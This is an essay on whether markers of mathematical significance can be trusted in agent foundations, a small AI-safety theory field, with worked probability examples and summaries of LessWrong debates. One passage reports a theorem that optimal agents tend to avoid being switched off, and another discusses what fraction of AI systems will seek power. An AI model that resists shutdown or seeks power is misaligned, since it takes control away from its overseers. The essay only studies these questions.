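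The strongest recent acceptance came in 2025, when the Conference on Learning Theory, the leading meeting in that subject, accepted Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds by its own standards. Its reviewers work on such bounds themselves and can tell whether a new one improves on the old. In 2016, by contrast, an external reviewer who had looked at several MIRI papers said that their authors had no real feeling for computer science, and reviewers were divided over Kosoy's draft. The 2025 acceptance shows that the bounds are new and interesting to learning theorists. It doesn't show whether an AI system built on them would be safe, which the reviewers had no reason to consider.

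### Theorems about agents from other groups

Researchers at universities and companies also prove theorems about idealized agents, usually without calling the work agent foundations. At the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues presented a proof that in many simple environments, for most possible goals, an agent does best to keep its options open, for example by avoiding being switched off. In 2024 another major conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations, gave an honourable mention in its paper awards to Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind for proving that any agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximately correct model of what causes what.

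The following year, Richens, Everitt and two colleagues published a related theorem at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They showed how to extract a model of the world from any agent that is good enough at a wide range of goals with many steps. To find out how likely the agent thinks a button press is to open a door, for example, you could give it a choice between two goals for the next 100 presses, that the door opens at most 50 times or that it opens more than 50 times. You would design the task so that the agent's first move shows which goal it has chosen. A capable agent picks the goal it is more likely to achieve. You then repeat this with other numbers in place of 50. If the agent switches goals at around 70, it is behaving as if the probability is about 70 per cent. The estimate is more exact with a longer series of presses or a more capable agent.

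These papers make it harder to explain the cool reception of MIRI's work by saying that AI researchers dislike abstract theorems about ideal agents. Richens and his colleagues' theorems apply to any agent that performs well enough, including a trained neural network. Logical induction describes a reasoner that somebody would have to approximate deliberately, and nobody has shown that trained systems resemble it. That difference supports Dewey's doubts about the theory's usefulness, but it matters less in judging the mathematics. Richens's papers may also have found more readers because they came from a famous laboratory.

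## Whether the markers carry over to agent foundations

Outside experts have now judged a handful of theorems about agents, but a funder might still ask whether mathematicians' markers mean anything in such a small field. The argument that they do has four premises:

1. The markers track significance in mathematics and theoretical computer science.
2. They do so because of conditions that one can identify: people make independent attempts at problems, outsiders pose the problems, many people could use a result, and the judges have no stake in it.
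3. Agent foundations meets these conditions or has substitutes for them.
4. Significance as theory is what the field needs.

If premise 3 is false, the markers are unreliable in agent foundations. If premise 4 is false, they may be reliable signs of a quality that the field doesn't need.

### Do the markers work in large fields?

The best evidence that they do is that markers produced by different people at different times agree. Articles that the editors of *Mathematical Reviews* admired on publication were about 19 times as likely as others to become highly cited years later.

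Nobody can measure significance without the markers, because the editors, prize committees and historians who decide which theorems mattered all look at solved problems, links and later uses. A study that compares the markers with expert opinion is therefore partly comparing them with themselves. Tao says that most qualities of good mathematics are subjective, and that many are hard to measure precisely except in hindsight. He also warns that people who fix a definition of good mathematics may not recognize exotic kinds of progress outside it. Nobody can count the results missed in this way.

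The reasoning isn't entirely circular, though, because whether a stranger's proof needs the regularity lemma doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the lemma. The premise therefore looks safe for judgements people make decades later. It is less safe for judgements in the first year or two, when program committees agree about which papers are weak but much less about which are strong.

### Why numbers and outsiders matter

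An example with invented numbers illustrates the case for premise 2. Suppose a problem is equally likely to be easy, so that each person who tries it has a 20 per cent chance of solving it, or hard, so that each has a 1 per cent chance. If three people try separately, all three will fail 51 per cent of the time if the problem is easy (0.8³) and 97 per cent of the time if it is hard (0.99³). Three failures therefore raise the probability that the problem is hard from 50 to 65 per cent. If thirty people try, all of them will fail 0.12 per cent of the time if the problem is easy and 74 per cent of the time if it is hard, so thirty failures raise the probability to 99.8 per cent.

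That holds only if the attempts are independent. If all thirty people studied with the same teacher and try the same approach, they have in effect made one attempt, which favours "hard" by only 1.2 to 1. If they have three approaches among them, the figure is 1.9 to 1 again. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rule of thumb that n people whose answers have correlation r count as about n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.3, thirty people count as about three, and three hundred count as only slightly more. The rule was made for estimating averages, so it is only a rough guide here, but it shows why a field gains little by adding people who think alike.

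The strength of the evidence from reuse also depends on the number of potential users. Suppose each has a 5 per cent chance of using a valuable result and a 0.5 per cent chance of using a poor one. With twenty potential users, a valuable result has a 36 per cent chance of going unused and a poor one a 90 per cent chance, so a lack of uses favours "poor" by only 2.5 to 1. With two hundred, it favours "poor" by about 10,000 to 1. Disuse of a known result is therefore strong evidence against it in a large field but only weak evidence in a small one. If at least one of the twenty does use the result, that favours "valuable" by nearly 7 to 1, provided that the user has no other motive. If friendship raised each person's chance of using the result to 6 per cent for a valuable one and 3 per cent for a poor one, at least one use would favour "valuable" by only about 1.6 to 1.

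A judge's stake matters for the same reason. Suppose an unconnected expert praises 60 per cent of good results and 20 per cent of mediocre ones, and criticizes the rest. This expert's praise favours "good" by 3 to 1, and their criticism favours "mediocre" by 2 to 1. A friend of the author might praise 90 per cent of good results and 60 per cent of mediocre ones, and criticize the rest. The friend's praise favours "good" by only 1.5 to 1, but their criticism favours "mediocre" by 4 to 1. What members of a small field say against their own side therefore deserves particular attention.

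Hallett valued problems from outside a theory because nobody could have designed the theory to fit them. A commenter on *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, a post on LessWrong, the web forum where much of agent foundations appears, gives another reason. People with very different concepts find it hard to agree on which concepts are right, but they can easily agree that something didn't work before and works now, so the commenter thinks groups form around solved problems. The commenter mentions one rare exception, the Church–Turing thesis, which says that Turing's machines can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. According to the commenter, it cleared up everyone's confusion at once.

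That exception is also the best objection to premise 2. Turing's definition won acceptance with few judges and few potential users, through an argument that anyone could examine. Large fields also fall short of the conditions. The specialists who attacked the unit distance problem mostly shared the same tools, so their failures amounted to fewer independent attempts than the number of specialists suggests. The four conditions therefore explain most of why the markers work, but a result can also earn trust without many judges or users if strangers can check the reason for believing in it.

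### What a few dozen people can supply

Agent foundations doesn't meet the conditions by itself. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of about 620 people work full time on technical AI safety. It counts ten for MIRI's work on agent foundations, which it marks as closed in 2024. Suppose that forty people now work on agent foundations, four on each of ten problems. If the four people on a problem have two approaches between them, their failures favour "hard" by about 1.5 to 1. Reaching 10 to 1 would take eleven independent approaches to a single problem, which would require more than a quarter of the field even if everyone had a different approach.

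A lack of reuse would favour "poor" by 10 to 1 only if a result had about fifty potential users. A potential user is someone who has understood the result and is working on something it might fit, and few results in agent foundations can have fifty of them inside the field. The failure of searches to find any later use of Cartesian frames is therefore only weak evidence that they are poor. The lack of use is slightly stronger evidence against finite factored sets, because many statisticians outside the field work on inferring causes from data and could use a better method. But most of them have probably never heard of this one.

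One argument for premise 3 is that the field is less closed than its size suggests. LessWrong's *Agent Foundations*, an index of posts up to February 2026, includes announcements of meetings at Carnegie Mellon University in 2025 and 2026, a prize, fellowships, and a public list of open problems that Cole Wyeth compiled in 2024. These bring in new people, though newcomers trained by the founders are likely to learn the founders' approach, in which case each adds less than one independent attempt. The index also includes *A mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism* (2023) by David Matolcsi, who also wrote introductions to the theory. By the calculation about friends, a few reviews like that count for more than a lot of praise.

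How much is lost differs from marker to marker:

| Marker | What it needs from a community | What survives in a field of a few dozen |
|---|---|---|
| Solved open problem | Many independent attempts at a question that the solvers didn't choose | Most of it if outsiders posed the question and tried it first, and very little if the solvers' own group did |
| Unification | Earlier results that people already cared about | Nearly all of it, because the evidence is in the proofs |
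| Connection | Specialists on both sides who can say whether the link surprises or helps them | The transfer of a method, which anyone can check, but not the surprise |
| Fruitfulness | Enough people to take up the new questions | The quality of the questions, but not the number of people working on them |
| Reuse | Many potential users with no tie to the author | A single use by a stranger, which counts for a lot, while a lack of uses counts for little |

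Unification is the marker least affected by the small size of the community. One careful reader can check which properties follow from logical induction's condition about traders, and a community is needed only to judge whether those properties were worth having. A small community weakens surprise most, because few people know both of the subjects a result connects well enough to have expected anything about the connection.

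In principle, fruitfulness suits a young field because it concerns future work. *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?* proposes it as a test for safety research: whether a line of work will open up others that lead to better frameworks. The post describes a conversation with the researcher John Wentworth about natural abstraction, his idea that different minds will tend to settle on the same high-level concepts. Wentworth didn't yet consider it a good framework, but he expected it to produce a better one and guessed that the right one was perhaps three steps away. The post notes that people may not be able to answer the question accurately. A prediction like Wentworth's is one person's intuition until somebody has taken the steps and it can be checked.

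### Substitutes for a large community

Judges from established fields are the best substitute so far. They are numerous, have no stake in agent foundations, and already have standards, as did the learning theorists who accepted Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds. But they judge work by what their own fields need, so this works only for results that contribute to an existing subject. New definitions are the hardest to get recognized, as with *Inductive Coherence* in 2016, because their value depends on theorems that nobody has proved yet.

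A researcher also has to know which established field a result belongs to. Wyeth (2026), in *"We are confused about agency"*, criticizes the culture around agent foundations for valuing cleverness over scholarship and for underestimating the slow, cumulative progress of universities. He notes that statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other subjects already contain a great deal about agency. One reader replied that he had searched several of these areas for what he needed and found little of it. Both may be right, since a large literature can still omit a particular question. Even so, a researcher has to search these fields to tell whether a result is new or an old one in new vocabulary.

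Taking problems from other fields works well when the problems are old and people have tried hard to solve them, as with the grain of truth. Control theory, which engineers use to design thermostats and autopilots, has more such problems. In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved that each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it remove at most one more bit of disorder than the best blind controller could. The answer to one yes-or-no question can therefore at most halve the number of equally likely states that the best blind controller would leave. The theorem interests agent foundations researchers because it connects how much an agent achieves with how much it must know, and by late 2025 they were explaining and discussing it on LessWrong.

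This substitute fails if researchers choose the problem after they have the method. Suppose a method without merit has a 3 per cent chance of settling any given neglected question by luck. Someone who tries it on a hundred questions has a 95 per cent chance of settling at least one, and can then present that one as a problem from outside. Researchers can avoid this by naming the problem in advance, as Bloom did with his 68 Erdős problems, or by reporting every question they tried.

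AI systems could supply some of the missing attempts. Epoch AI spent up to $300 per attempt in its first round on Bloom's list, so a group could run thirty attempts at one of its own open problems for $9,000 or less. If a model succeeds, the problem was probably easy, and the group learns this before building a reputation on it. If all thirty fail, that is weaker evidence of difficulty than thirty human failures, because runs of one model share their training and tend to fail together. Using several different models would be better, and they have to try before anyone publishes the solution, since a model may otherwise reproduce it. Such a test can show that a problem is hard, but not whether it was worth posing.

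Machine checking can settle almost completely whether a proof is correct. That would help agent foundations more than most fields, because few people can referee its papers. An outsider who trusted the proofs could go straight to asking whether the theorem matters. Someone would still have to read the definitions to see whether they mean what the author says they mean, because the machine doesn't check that.

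It also doesn't cover relevance. *Admissibility of Mathematical Evidence* describes getting an AI system to produce valid mathematics in support of Time Cube, a crank theory about the nature of a day. LessWrong's moderators judged the post slightly below their standard for new writers, and it gives no details, but the claim is easy to believe because any consistent set of assumptions has valid consequences. The post concludes that people can now fake surprise by asking a model for valid constructions that lead to a startling conclusion. Agent foundations researchers should worry about this more than number theorists do, because their field has always used formal models to argue about the real world.

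AI referees are the weakest substitute at present. The model in Gangloff's study did only a little better than chance at picking the more cited of two results, and a model has even less evidence to use in a field of a few dozen people. Its training data includes thousands of opinions about the prime number theorem, but most of the text about logical induction probably comes from the inventors and their friends. The model may therefore repeat the insiders' opinion while appearing independent. Researchers could test newer models on theorems from other small fields whose importance is now clear, as long as the models' training data doesn't reveal how important the theorems turned out to be.

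With all of these in place, premise 3 would be partly true. A result can earn much the same credit in agent foundations as anywhere else if an established field accepts it or if it solves a problem outsiders had already worked on. But the field's most ambitious work consists of new concepts that no other field has asked for, and these can't earn that credit yet.

### Neither mathematics nor science

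Even reliable markers of theoretical significance would be of limited use if agent foundations needed something else. Alex Altair works on the subject full time, and *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science* describes the mission of his research group, Dovetail, as making the arrival of powerful AI safer through "foundational mathematics research". In an earlier conversation, Altair and Elizabeth, another LessWrong writer, discussed what would count as an accepted framework in a field that is more like mathematics than science. One possibility was a set of methods that people agree will solve problems.

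Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations*, compares the field with science and mathematics. Scientists look for a theory that explains something they have observed, and test it by its predictions. Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms, which don't have to describe anything real. Altair wants to understand a real phenomenon, agents, almost entirely by mathematical methods. He doesn't yet know which mathematical objects are the right ones, and thinks this makes the work harder than either mathematics or science.

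People often ask Altair what experiments he plans to run. He says this is like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He can't experiment on powerful agents, because they don't exist yet and he expects them to be deadly by default. He doesn't think experiments on present models would help either, because he thinks those models don't show the phenomenon he is studying. In most sciences, people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. With AI, Altair thinks, we already know the laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, and need to work out what will happen, such as what fraction of AI systems will seek power or resources as a step towards other goals. He thinks the answers already follow from what we know, as the truth of a conjecture follows from the axioms.

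Altair's main precedent is the theory of computation. Computation is the same whether it happens in gears, transistors or a person with a pencil, so once people had a good definition, they could make progress without checking against reality. Altair says Archimedes couldn't have found the theory, because nothing in his life pointed him towards the idea of a computing machine. But he thinks people in Charles Babbage's time, the early nineteenth century, could have found it without inventing the transistor if the world had depended on it. People worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer.

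If the precedent holds, it is the best defence of premise 4. Turing's definition was significant by every marker and also described the machines engineers later built, so anyone judging it purely as theory would have picked the right idea. But Altair's account shows how the premise could fail. If the aim is to describe real agents, a theorem could solve an open problem, unify ten older ideas, attract users for decades, and still be about the wrong objects.

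Altair first wrote that Turing developed the theory so that people could build better computers. Readers objected that Turing's 1936 paper was aimed at Hilbert's question about a decision procedure, which was pure mathematics, and Altair accepted that he might be wrong. The correction supports premise 4, because it shows that theory pursued for its own sake can turn out to be useful. But it also means that Turing had a precise question from Hilbert to test his definition on, while Altair is still looking for the right definitions and has no such question to test them on.

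### Remembering only the successes

The longest reply to Altair came from an anonymous critic outside AI safety. The critic argued that for every simplified model that captures something important about a complicated system, a great many similar-looking models don't, and only testing them against data shows which kind you have. Powerful agents may not exist, but humans do, and so do AI models that anyone can easily question. If a theory of agency doesn't help us understand either, the critic saw no reason to trust it about the first dangerous AI system, which will probably be messier than the theory assumes. As an example from the theory of computation, the critic said that proving a program runs in polynomial time doesn't help if it still takes too long to be practical.

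Altair replied that the critic had taken him too literally. By experiments he meant things like training small neural networks, and he said he constantly worried about whether his assumptions matched reality. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it. After more than three years he didn't have such a theory, and he wouldn't be surprised if it took a few more. This is reasonable for early work, but it means that people can't yet judge the work by its applications and have only the markers and their own intuitions to go on.

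The critic's other objection was that people remember only the successes. We tell stories about abstract mathematics that later proved useful, and about Einstein saying he would have felt sorry for God if an eclipse had refuted his theory, but not about the far larger number of elegant theories that came to nothing. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat definition, and intuitive notions like consciousness still lack one.

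Another reader answered that many basic scientific ideas began as pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory, and Erwin Schrödinger's guess that hereditary material is a crystal without a repeating pattern. The reader added that most experiments also fail, and that a rare success can make up for a great many failures. The critic replied that people learned which of these ideas were right because experiments later corrected or confirmed them. The critic's argument is stronger, because a high failure rate is harmless only if people find out which attempts failed, and Altair's method can't show this until the theory is finished. Altair's other examples allowed earlier checks. Cosmologists can't rerun the universe, but they can observe it with telescopes, and the physicists whose first nuclear reactor worked at the first attempt had already measured many smaller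 piles that couldn't sustain a reaction.

A third reader, Mateusz Bagiński, thought the theory of agents might turn out more like the study of complex systems than like the theory of computation. Biologists found by measurement that an animal's energy use grows roughly as the 3/4 power of its weight, so an animal 10,000 times heavier needs only about 1,000 times as much energy. Theorists later derived the pattern from the way blood vessels branch. They probably wouldn't have looked for that derivation without the measurements.

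Nate Showell compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists can't test because its effects would appear only at enormous energies. Altair answered that he is trying to build a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This seems to conflict with his view that present models don't show the phenomenon. Wyeth offered one prediction from nearby work. He had expected language models, without special training, to predict sequences drawn from Solomonoff's universal distribution fairly well, and they apparently did. That distribution favours sequences that short programs can produce. He called the evidence very loose.

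Logical induction would allow a more direct test. If a language model gives "A or B" a higher probability than the sum of its probabilities for A and for B, a trader betting at those probabilities could make a safe profit. A single inconsistency wouldn't violate the theory, which concerns the long run, but researchers could measure whether such profits shrink as models get more time to think. If the profits did shrink, that would be some reason to think the theorem is about something real.

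### An engineering problem

Wyeth, who wrote the 2025 paper on the grain of truth, doubts premise 4 for a different reason. He disagrees with the common claim in the field that "we are confused about agency" and says the subject resembles biology. Life has general principles, such as evolution, and common limits, such as those from thermodynamics, but no short theory covers its great variety of mechanisms. He thinks expected utility theory works well for ideal agents, but he sees no reason to expect an elegant theory for agents with limited time and memory. He sees AI safety as an engineering problem, more like landing on the moon than discovering relativity, and thinks it needs answers to specific questions, such as what it means for one system to reliably let another correct it. He makes an exception for Kosoy and Appel, who work on the general question and are, he thinks, very good at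 it.

One reply was that the flaws in expected utility theory are clues to a better one, as anomalies in physics were before Einstein. Another was that engineers can treat a problem as engineering only when they understand its principles, and that safety research is where rocketry was when it had little more than a basic equation. A commenter also argued that a theory of limited agents should become the existing theory as the limits are removed. Wyeth answered that an elegant theory would have to meet this condition if there were one, but that this doesn't show there is one.

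If Wyeth is right, unification is a poor guide to which results are significant in agent foundations, because the most elegant theory needn't cover the mechanisms that matter. Solved problems would still be a good guide if the problems came from safety engineers. His own work on theoretically ideal agents gives his view some support. He points out that approximations to AIXI tend to become opaque as they run, so a perfectly understood design can still produce an agent whose reasoning nobody can follow.

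People who agree that the field needs more contact with evidence may disagree about much else. *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 series of posts by the pseudonymous writer Fernand0, considers the argument that agent foundations contains a lot of bunk, that data would improve some of it, and that the field therefore needs more empirical grounding. In one post, *Bunk in AF*, two imaginary people accept both premises for different reasons. Alice thinks that failed attempts are normal in a young field and that those data could improve belong somewhere else. Bob thinks there is no real field, only some ideas that could become experiments. Fernand0 concludes that agent foundations either is possible as a non-empirical field or doesn't really exist. That choice seems too stark. The theory of computation needs no data for its proofs, but people still had to observe that real machines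 behave as the theory describes.

A calculation shows how much premise 4 matters. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of a field's results are significant, and solving an open problem raises a result's chance of being significant to 40 per cent. If, again with invented numbers, one significant result in five helps to make AI safe and one in fifty of the others does, then a result picked at random has about a 4 per cent chance of helping. A result that solves an open problem has about a 9 per cent chance. The marker multiplies the odds of significance by 6, but the odds of usefulness by only about 2.6. If significant results were no more likely than others to help, it wouldn't change the odds of usefulness at all.
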